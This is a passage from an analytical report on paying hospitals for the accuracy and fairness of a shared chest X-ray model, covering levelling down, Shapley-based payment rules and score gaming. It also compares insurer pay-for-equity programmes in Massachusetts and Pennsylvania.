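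The best argument for the combined scheme is that levelling down reduces the payout from the accuracy pool, but when the two pools are equal, a larger payout from the bias pool can cancel this loss. Each point of overall AUROC is worth 1.2 MU to the consortium, and each point of bias costs it 0.6 MU. If half of the test patients are young, making the model one point worse for them lowers overall AUROC by roughly half a point (ignoring comparisons between a young and an old patient). The accuracy pool then pays out 0.6 MU less and the bias pool 0.6 MU more. If fewer than half of the patients are young, the consortium would gain money by making the model worse for them.

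A single hospital can gain even more. If Z makes the model one point worse for the young, its contribution to the bias falls from −1 to −2 and its bias reward rises from 40.7 to 43.2 MU. With half the test patients young, its accuracy reward falls by only about 0.6 MU. Z could do this without malice, for example by deciding not to correct the labels on its young patients' scans.

A smaller bias pool reduces this problem. In the formula with $\lambda$, levelling down costs the consortium money if $\lambda$ is smaller than the favoured group's share of the test set. Equal pools mean $\lambda = 0.5$.

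Levelling down is also common when researchers change the training method to close gaps. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) tested such methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, including three that penalised a model during training for treating groups differently. As the penalty increased, the gaps in missed disease and false alarms disappeared, but AUROC fell considerably for every group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found the same pattern in other image classifiers.

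The loss of accuracy can be large. Tomar used census data to examine a method that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served group.

A case from advertising shows that this can happen outside the laboratory. Meta agreed in a settlement to reduce differences in who sees adverts for opportunities. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the measured differences but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts.

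A better way to close a gap is to improve the model's performance for the disfavoured group. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method that adds artificial images to the training data. In a test that appears to use CheXpert, the method raised the AUROC for men, the disfavoured group, from 0.71 to 0.74, much closer to the figure for women. A bias reward that paid only for this kind of improvement would be much easier to defend.

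A consortium could pay for the model's performance in the worst-served group, the measure *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* recommends for evaluation. Paying for a smaller gap between groups can reward a worse model, as shown by *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), which compared several ways of reducing bias on NIH X-rays. The original model had a sex gap of 0.031 and an AUROC of 0.760 for the worse-served sex. One alternative had a slightly smaller gap, 0.030, but performed worse for both sexes, with an AUROC of only 0.749 for the worse-served sex. *FairLLaVA* (2026) similarly found that several AI systems for describing X-rays had small gaps on MIMIC-CXR but much lower overall performance than the best systems.

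If payments are based on the worst-served group, chance can decide which group that is. When Tomar changed only the random seed and, with it, the sample of records, the worst-served group differed in 58 percent of comparisons. A consortium should therefore define a few large groups in advance and average the results of several training runs.

A consortium could also keep the bias reward but pay it only if no group does worse than it did with an ordinary model trained first. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes methods that narrow gaps without lowering performance for any group. Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a fixed minimum, such as a share of cancers that the model must detect in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a similar condition, a fixed total number of adverts shown, prevented levelling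 down in simulated advertising.

A consortium may be able to reduce bias somewhat without paying anyone. Zhang and colleagues found that no method for helping the worst-served group did better than giving each group equal weight in training. A server might do something similar with little extra work, although the age bias in Pandl and colleagues' simulation hardly changed when every hospital had equal numbers of young and old patients.

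A measured gap can also come from wrong labels. A computer program produced the labels in MIMIC-CXR from written reports. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which the "no finding" label scored only 54 percent against radiologists' judgements on a measure that combines false and missed labels. If such errors are more common in one group, a bias reward pays for differences that may not exist in the patients.

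### Other ways to divide the money

The earlier example with three hospitals shows how much the choice of rule matters. Hospitals 1 and 2 treat the larger patient group, hospital 3 treats all patients in the smaller group, and scans from one group don't improve the model for the other. The table assumes 60 MU in total.

| Rule | Hospitals 1 and 2, each | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 26.2 | 7.7 |
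| Equal group weights | 18.9 | 22.2 |
| Bias reward alone | 0 | 51.6 |
| Accuracy and bias pools of 30 MU each | 13.1 | 29.6 |
| Accuracy minus half the gap ($\lambda$ = 0.5) | 20.9 | 18.2 |
| Performance in the worst-served group | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| What each hospital achieves alone | 27.7 | 4.6 |
| What the model loses if the hospital leaves | 18.5 | 23.1 |
| Equal shares | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 MU guaranteed, the rest by accuracy | 21.5 | 16.9 |

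The bias reward gives hospital 3 everything the pool pays out, because hospitals 1 and 2 tie as the largest contributors to the bias. This is hard to justify, since the patients of hospitals 1 and 2 make up 80 percent of the test set. Paying by number of patients would give hospital 3 only 12 MU.

Paying for performance on the worst-served group has a less extreme effect. Hospitals 1 and 2 still get some credit, because a model needs scans from both groups to serve both well. Splitting the money equally between this and accuracy would pay 18.1 MU each to hospitals 1 and 2 and 23.8 MU to hospital 3.

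Weighting the groups equally is the simplest correction if the disfavoured group is small. It would do little for the MIMIC-CXR pair, because the test set already had about as many old patients as young ones. If the consortium uses AUROC, it would also have to decide how to count comparisons between patients from different groups.

The rows for what a hospital achieves alone and what the model loses without it use two simple rules, which *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) compares with the Shapley value. Paying for what the model would lose helps hospital 3 because no other hospital has its scans, and the rule needs no information about patient groups. The advantage shrinks if other hospitals' scans also help hospital 3's patients. If they could supply 12 of the 20 points for its group, its payment would drop to 12 MU. As before, this rule gives no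 hospital credit for an improvement that either of two hospitals could have supplied.

Equal shares avoid the need to measure contributions. *Federated Inference* (2026) studied payments based on participants' predictions when the correct labels are unknown. When participants' data differed strongly, these payments could match the quality of participants' models less closely than equal shares did. Hospitals usually have labels, so this result may not apply to them, but it is a reason not to assume that score-based payments are always fairer than equal shares.

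A consortium could instead pay hospitals for their costs, as the fees in the European Health Data Space do. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists computing effort and reliability as grounds for payment, alongside the value of data. Someone would have to check a sample of each hospital's labels, or careless hospitals would be paid as much as careful ones.

A guaranteed minimum works with any score. If half of the money in the MIMIC-CXR example were paid as a minimum of 5 MU per hospital, the gap in accuracy pay would fall from 0.55 to 0.27 MU. The best arrangement for a small consortium is probably to cover verified costs first and divide the rest using equal group weights, provided no group does worse than under an ordinary model. Some free riding would still be possible, but hospitals would not have to bet on the direction of the bias.

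### Valuing single records for fairness

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) presents FairShap, a method that values single patient records instead of whole hospitals. It estimates how much each training record helps a model classify each person in a reference dataset. Averaging these estimates over the ill people in one group gives the record's contribution to detecting illness in that group. The difference between two groups' averages is the record's contribution to the gap in detection between them.

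Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver use these values to give some records more weight in training, and report fairer models with similar accuracy. A consortium could add up the values of a hospital's records and pay the hospital for the total. But if it paid only for narrowing the gap, it would have the same problem with levelling down, and whoever chose the reference dataset would strongly influence the payments.

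Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, combine a record's value for performance, $v_y$, with its value for fairness, $v_z$. They propose a weighted sum and a weighted product:

$$U = \alpha v_y + (1-\alpha)v_z \qquad\text{or}\qquad U = v_y^{\alpha}\, v_z^{1-\alpha}$$

If a record has a performance value of 0.9 and a fairness value of 0, the weighted sum with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.45 and the product is 0. The product suits a buyer who doesn't want better performance unless fairness improves too. But the product seems too harsh as a rule for paying hospitals, because a hospital with only favoured patients might be paid nothing for very useful scans.

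Pombal and colleagues tested their method on detecting fraud in more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts, with age as the protected characteristic. Values of $\alpha$ around 0.5 gave the best compromises, and fairness improved by up to 40 percentage points while performance fell by less than one. This suggests that reducing bias needn't lower accuracy much, though detecting fraud is quite different from reading X-rays.

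Their measure of fairness would be a poor basis for hospital payments. It gives a record a higher value if a model can't easily predict the person's group from it. An X-ray that clearly comes from an old person would therefore get a low fairness value, even if the consortium badly needed more X-rays of old people.

### Gaming the scores

When payment depends on a score, hospitals have a reason to raise the score even without improving what it measures. *MURIM* (2025) warns that rewarding a single factor can encourage harmful behaviour such as misreporting, and it combines several, including fairness and reliability. Adding factors may not help, since each can be open to manipulation. Mukhtiar and colleagues' survey includes an attack that deliberately increases a shared model's bias against some groups.

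A participant can raise its total Shapley payment by posing as several participants. In an example from *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), two sellers with identical data each get half of the payment. If one also sells a copy under a second name, its share rises to two thirds. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers the owner's total Shapley payment when extra data bring diminishing returns and the copies add nothing new.

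In the three-hospital example, hospital 1 could raise its accuracy reward from 26.2 to 32.8 MU by registering its scans twice, which would reduce hospital 2's reward to 19.5 MU. Hospitals could game the bias reward in a similar way. If Y registered as two hospitals that each contributed 1 point of bias instead of 2, both would be further from X, and Y's total would rise from 16.3 to 31.1 MU.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that dividing a dataset between several owners, without copying any of it, can raise the total payment for it when a model's improvement levels off as data accumulate. A hospital chain could do this without deception by having each of its sites join separately. Independent hospitals would then receive less for the same scans.

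Lee and colleagues propose calculating a value for every record and paying each owner the sum, which doesn't depend on how the others group their data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, instead group similar records before calculating any values. In their tests, a participant who submitted copies or near copies earned 1.74 times as much as an honest participant would have under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times as much under their method.

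Burnat and Davidson also prove that no rule can pay exact Shapley values to everyone who registers and still prevent participants from gaining by splitting their data. If the parts contain no similar records, the organiser needs outside evidence of who owns them. Ownership is easier to establish for hospitals than for anonymous sellers, because a contract can define all sites with the same owner as one member.

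Hospitals could also exaggerate the value of their data. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that several common scores allow this and proposes a variant, Truth-Shapley, that resists it. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards participants for agreeing with one another on shared cases, after correcting for chance agreement. The method needs no common test set with correct answers, and honest reporting pays best if most participants are honest. But a hospital with unusual patients may disagree with the others for good reasons, so the method could again pay it less.

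*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping part of the test private, auditing the participants with the most room for manipulation, and imposing penalties strong enough to deter cheating. It warns that too much enforcement can also discourage useful cooperation. In a hospital consortium, a private test set would make it harder to tailor data to the score, but also harder for a hospital to show that its low score is a mistake. An independent auditor with access to the test set could check disputed scores.

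## Insurer payments for narrower gaps and for less biased AI

Some insurers already pay hospitals, doctors or health plans to reduce differences in care between patient groups, much as a bias reward would pay for reducing differences in a model's performance. There is little evidence so far that these payments narrow the gaps. Some payment formulas reward luck, or put hospitals with many minority patients at a disadvantage.

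### An early scheme in Massachusetts

MassHealth, the Massachusetts Medicaid programme, has paid hospitals for equal treatment longer than almost any other insurer has. *Experience Incentivizing Reduction of Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Erfani et al., 2023) reviewed its payments to 60 hospitals from 2011 to 2020. Together, the hospitals could earn between $1.5 million and $17 million a year, so the average hospital could earn only about $280,000 even in the best year.

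MassHealth counted missed opportunities, meaning cases in which a patient did not receive recommended care such as treatment for smoking. It then calculated how much the missed share varied between racial and ethnic groups:

$$\text{BGV} = \sum_g p_g\,(m_g - \bar m)^2$$

Here $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the patients, $m_g$ is the share of opportunities missed in that group, and $\bar m$ is the share missed overall. Hospitals with a lower between-group variance (BGV) than others earned more.

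This formula can penalise a hospital for having a mixed group of patients. Suppose two hospitals both miss 20 percent of opportunities with White patients and 30 percent with Black patients. The variance is 0.000475 at the first hospital, where 5 percent of patients are Black, and 0.0025 at the second, where half are. The second hospital looks about five times as unequal, although both hospitals have the same miss rate for each group. Erfani and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend designs that protect safety-net hospitals.

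The variance also does not show which group gets better care. Across the 16 measures that MassHealth used for at least four years, White and Asian patients missed more care than Black and Hispanic patients did. White patients therefore gained most from the narrower differences.

On those 16 measures, the missed share fell from 47 to 20 percent over four years and the variance fell by about a third. The square root of the variance, a group's typical distance from the overall rate, fell from 2.8 to 2.3 percentage points. But as a proportion of the missed share, that distance grew from 6 to 11 percent. Whether inequality fell therefore depends on whether it is measured in points or proportions. Erfani and colleagues do not credit the payments with either change, because every hospital took part and there was no comparison group.

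### The current programme for hospitals

MassHealth began a much larger programme in 2023. According to the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association's *ONE YEAR IN*, hospitals can earn $2.2 billion over five years, including $875 million they contribute themselves. A summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Massachusetts' Section 1115 Waiver Approval* (2022), gives a slightly higher total, with $400 million a year for private hospitals and $90 million for Cambridge Health Alliance, a public system.

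The hospitals themselves contribute 40 percent of the money they can earn. If each hospital paid in proportion to what it could earn, and earned in proportion to its score, a hospital scoring below 40 out of 100 would lose money.

For 2026 and 2027, MassHealth's *Performance Assessment Methodology Manual* (2026) gives 20 of the 100 points in a hospital's score for narrower gaps. With payments of $440 million a year, those 20 points are worth $88 million, or about $1.5 million per hospital. Most of the score rewards better records and procedures, such as screening patients for hunger and housing problems, providing interpreters and training staff.

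The manual scores most gaps as follows:

1. MassHealth selects measures on which racial or ethnic groups differed significantly across the state, such as follow-up after a stay for mental illness.
2. It compares this year's gap with the gap in a baseline year, usually 2023.
3. A hospital gets 10 points if the gap has narrowed by 2 percentage points, 7 if it has narrowed by 1, and 4 if it has not widened. It gets a bonus point for exceeding the goal.
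4. MassHealth uses the hospital's own gap or the statewide gap, whichever gives the better score. The hospital's own gap counts only if it had at least 30 patients in each group and a baseline gap of at least 2 points.
5. A hospital gets no credit for narrowing a gap at the expense of the group that was better off.

The hospital's score comes from two measures, broadly the two on which it does best.

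In one of the manual's examples, the share of patients statewide who are offered brief counselling about alcohol rises from 41 to 42 percent among White patients and from 22 to 28 percent among Black patients. The gap narrows by 5 points, so a hospital scored on this measure gets full marks and the bonus even if it did nothing. Here too, hospitals can free ride, but the statewide score also protects those with too few patients for a reliable score of their own.

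In another example, a hospital counsels 22 percent of its White patients and 21.3 percent of its Black patients. It has no gap to close, although its White patients get counselling about half as often as White patients elsewhere in the state. The hospital still gets 7 points, because the statewide gap narrowed by 1 point.

It is too early to say whether the programme narrows gaps, because until 2026 hospitals only had to report them. MassHealth (2026) says that in 2024 more than half of hospitals had complete race and ethnicity records for over 80 percent of patients. Hospitals screened an average of 66 percent of patients for social needs. This is already above the 2027 goal of 60 percent for inpatients, so the goal may no longer lead many hospitals to screen more. The Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association's *Monday Report* announced that by April 2026 every acute-care hospital in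 the state had earned a certificate for improving access and closing gaps in care.

The programme is still running. MassHealth updated its technical requirements in June 2026, and the current federal approval lasts until December 2027.

### Contracts with a private insurer

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, the state's largest non-profit health plan, added similar payments to its contracts with groups of doctors in 2023. *Launching Financial Incentives for Physician Groups to Improve Equity of Care* (Rodriguez, Epstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. A fifth of the rewards depend on narrowing racial and ethnic gaps. The insurer compares each group with its own past performance rather than with other groups, and does not cut a group's payment if a gap widens.

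An "equity weight" raises the reward for improvement when a provider group started with a larger gap or treats more minority patients. A group with a poor record can therefore earn more than one that closed its gaps years ago. This drawback seems acceptable, at least for a few years, because the weight directs money to the patients with the most to gain.

The insurer's principles include not paying for gaps that narrow because care got worse, and not penalising doctors with more diverse patients (Friedberg and Silva, 2023, *How measurement science influenced the design of a pay-for-equity program*). The contracts enforce the first principle with a minimum standard of quality.

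The measures differ between contracts. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts (2022) announced that Beth Israel Lahey Health would start with diabetes care and blood pressure. Tufts Medicine's contract also covers colorectal cancer screening and check-ups for children, according to Becker's *Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, Tufts Medicine strike pay-for-equity contract*. With that contract, 53 percent of the insurer's members had participating clinicians.

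The results so far describe how the groups prepared but don't show whether gaps narrowed. *Fostering innovation in health equity* (Coppola, 2024), an article from the insurer's own news service, reports "early progress", but the underlying study consists of interviews and observations. *Accountable care organization changes in equity of ambulatory care quality* measures gaps from 2019 to 2022, before the payments started. It mentions contracts for 2023 and 2024, but how many remain in force is unclear.

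Contracts that pay for overall quality may also narrow some gaps. Song, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *Lower- Versus Higher-Income Populations in the Alternative Quality Contract*, studied the same insurer's earlier contracts of this kind. Measures of whether patients received recommended care improved by 1.2 percentage points a year more in poorer areas than in richer ones, but patients' health outcomes did not improve more in poorer areas.

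### Pennsylvania's payments for infant check-ups

The best evidence on the results of such payments comes from Pennsylvania. In 2020 its Medicaid programme began paying health plans extra if more Black infants received the recommended check-ups. Jarlenski, Bilfield and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Child Visits After Adoption of an Equity-Focused Payment Incentive in Medicaid*, followed 119,326 infants born between 2018 and 2022.

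The share of Black infants with enough check-ups was 3 percent lower after the payments began, a change that could be due to chance. Among other infants, it fell by 6 percent. The rate for Black infants appeared to rise in the southwest of the state and fall in the southeast. Jarlenski and colleagues think some plans were more ready than others, and they recommend following the programme for longer. The COVID-19 pandemic began shortly after the payments did, which makes the effect of the payments hard to isolate.

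A payment for narrower gaps would have rewarded this result. If the rates had started at 50 percent for Black infants and 60 percent for others, they would have fallen to 48.5 and 56.4 percent, narrowing the gap by 2.1 points while both groups received less care. Pennsylvania avoided this by paying for improvement among Black infants.

### Gap, improvement or fixed standard

An insurer can pay hospitals for narrowing the gap between groups, for improving results in the worse-served group, or for reaching a fixed standard in that group. Suppose four hospitals compete for 60 MU. The table shows the percentage of patients who receive recommended follow-up before and after a year of payments. The first two rules divide the money in proportion to the points gained, and the third divides it equally among hospitals that reach 75 percent for the worse-served group.

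| Hospital | Better-served group | Worse-served group | Paid for gap | Paid for improvement | Paid for standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, improving | 80 → 80 | 60 → 66 | 25.7 | 30 | 0 |
| Safety-net, improving | 62 → 68 | 58 → 64 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Wealthy, unchanged | 90 → 90 | 85 → 85 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Declining | 80 → 72 | 60 → 60 | 34.3 | 0 | 0 |

The gap rule pays most to the hospital that got worse. If the insurer gave no credit for such declines, as under MassHealth's ban, the first hospital would receive the whole 60 MU. The safety-net hospital would still get nothing, although all its patients receive better care than before.

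Paying for improvement helps the safety-net hospital most. It also works where nearly all patients belong to one group, because it doesn't need a second group for comparison. A Blue Cross employee interviewed by Rodriguez and colleagues objected that the gap remains if everyone's care improves equally. That is true, but patients in the worse-served group are still better off, so improvement seems the better basis for payment. The insurer can still track the gap without basing payments on it.

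The fixed standard favours hospitals that were already doing well, which often have more money or patients who are easier to treat. But it does pay the wealthy hospital for keeping its care good, which is an advantage over the improvement rule, which pays nothing for that.

Insurers can combine the rules. For staff training and several other measures, MassHealth gives a hospital 7 of 10 points for improving by a set amount, even if it remains below the minimum standard. Pennsylvania requires plans with lower overall rates to improve more before they earn the full payment. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts does roughly the reverse, using equity weights to pay more for the same improvement where the initial gap was larger. The Blue Cross approach is probably better for organisations with many disadvantaged patients.

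### Small numbers of patients

Chance has a large effect on all three measures, and most of all on the gap. Suppose a hospital has 30 White and 30 Black patients a year, and that in the long run 60 percent of the White patients and 40 percent of the Black patients receive follow-up. One patient more or less changes a group's rate by 3.3 points. Even if care stays the same, the numbers vary from year to year by about this much (standard deviation):

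| Measure | Variation due to chance |
|---|---|
| Rate in one group, for comparison with a standard | 9 points |
| Change in one group's rate | 13 points |
| Change in the gap | 18 points |

The change in the gap varies most because it depends on four rates, two in each year. MassHealth's goal is only 2 points, so this hospital would get full marks nearly half the time without changing anything if there were no ban on declines. Even with 1,000 patients in each group, it would do so about 31 percent of the time.

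If any fall in White patients' rate disqualified the hospital, its chance of getting full marks by luck would drop to about one in eight. But a hospital that really raised Black patients' rate by 5 points would get full marks only about one time in five.

Using the better of the hospital's and the state's scores protects small hospitals from bad luck but also lets them benefit from good luck. Choosing the best two measures increases that benefit. An insurer could reduce the effect of chance by combining results from several years or several similar hospitals, though a hospital would then wait longer for its reward or share it with others.

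Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts instead requires a minimum number of patients. Six of its 14 groups of doctors had too few minority patients to qualify for the reward, but the insurer still helped them pay for better records and joint improvement projects.

### Paying for less biased AI

Payments for narrower gaps in care could discourage hospitals from using biased AI, but only if the AI affects the care that the insurer measures. A chest X-ray model that misses more pneumonia in Black patients would not change the gap in alcohol counselling that MassHealth measures. Parikh and Helmchen (2022) proposed a more direct approach, in which insurers reward bias mitigation when they pay for clinical AI.

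For example, an insurer that pays $50 each time a model reads a scan might add $5 if the model detects at least 85 percent of cases in every large patient group. Like the fixed minimum that Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer, this condition would not reward narrowing a gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best.

Checking such a condition takes a lot of data. With 100 ill patients in a group, the measured detection rate could easily be 7 percentage points too high or too low. If 2 percent of patients have the disease, a hospital would need about 5,000 patients from that group to find 100 cases, so it makes more sense for the developer to test the model on patients from many hospitals. Paying each hospital by its own result could also bring back the original problem, because a hospital with an old scanner might lose the bonus even if the model was unbiased.

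Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, take a different approach, mainly asking how much an insurer should pay for AI and relying on regulators, clinical testing and ethical rules to limit bias. Their example is IDx-DR, a system that examines the eyes of people with diabetes without a doctor reviewing its findings. The paper lists the system's maker, Digital Diagnostics, among the authors' affiliations and discloses that two authors, including Abràmoff, have a conflict of interest.

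They favour a price that would let everyone have the examination without raising total spending. If insurers now pay $v_c$ per examination and a share $c$ of the patients who need it get one, the price with AI is

$$v_e = v_c \times c$$

If an examination costs $100 and half of patients get one, the AI price is $50, so the same budget covers every patient. Abràmoff and colleagues reject charging each hospital the full cost of developing and running a system, because probably only the richest hospitals could afford it.

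The formula sets a price based on past access. If an insurer calculated that price separately for each area, developers would earn least where patients most need better access. For example, the price would be $20 where only 20 percent of patients now get the examination. A single national price would avoid this. In either case, the insurer would pay the same for a biased system as for an unbiased one, provided that both are approved.

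In these examples, no insurer ties payment for AI to its performance across patient groups. Abràmoff and colleagues describe CMS's temporary extra payments to hospitals that use certain new AI systems, including one that detects strokes. To qualify in 2022, the technology had to be new, costly and a substantial clinical improvement. MassHealth's measures for 2025 to 2027 cover care, records and training, but not the AI that hospitals use. CMS may have changed its conditions since 2022, and other insurers may have stricter ones.

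### Costs, missing data and political resistance

Poor hospitals may struggle to earn any of these rewards, because they first have to hire staff and change their record systems. The Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association notes that MassHealth's programme pays only for performance and provides no money for getting started. Groups of doctors that include safety-net organisations told Rodriguez and colleagues that their patients' problems with food, housing and transport could slow improvement.

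Paying some of the money in advance would help. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts gave 12 organisations $25 million in grants, about $2 million each. Insurers could also use the same measures. One group of doctors stayed out of a Blue Cross improvement project because it wanted to see MassHealth's requirements first.

Records of patients' race are often missing or wrong. When Blue Cross lacks a patient's own answer, it estimates race and ethnicity from other information. In preliminary figures from one group of doctors, these estimates disagreed with the group's records for 49 percent of Black patients and 20 to 30 percent of Hispanic patients.

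Such errors usually make a gap look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the records put 20 percent of each in the other group, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. A hospital that corrected its records could lose its reward because the gap would seem to have widened by 4 points. MassHealth pays for both fuller records and narrower gaps, so a hospital that improves its records might do worse on the gap measure. Recalculating the baseline with the corrected records would largely solve this.

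Income is even harder to include. MassHealth's gap measures compare racial and ethnic groups among its own members, so a hospital that treated all its Medicaid patients worse than its privately insured patients would show no gap. Insurers would have to share data to detect this.

Payments that name a racial group may also face legal and political challenges. Opponents could argue that paying more to improve care for Black patients than for other patients is discriminatory. Supporters can reply that the money goes to hospitals or health plans and does not take care away from other patients. An insurer could avoid naming a race by rewarding improvement in whichever large group has the worst results, or among patients from poor neighbourhoods.

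Official language has already changed. The certificate that Massachusetts hospitals earned, formerly Health Care Equity, is now called Excellent Health Outcomes for All. Advancing health equity was one of MassHealth's five goals for 2022 to 2027 but is not among the four draft goals for 2028 to 2032. The draft does not say whether the hospital payments will continue. In September 2026 the state announced that it planned to request a five-year extension of the wider Medicaid arrangement, according to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Health and Human Services' *2028 – 2032 1115 Demonstration Extension Request* (2026). CMS would have to approve the extension.

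Even if the equity payments continue, cuts elsewhere could outweigh them. The hospital association expects more than 258,000 people in Massachusetts to lose health insurance because of the federal law signed in July 2025. Hospitals have to cover the yearly deficit in the state fund for uninsured patients, which the association estimates could grow from $300 million to about $800 million. The extra $500 million would be more than hospitals can earn in a year from the whole equity programme.
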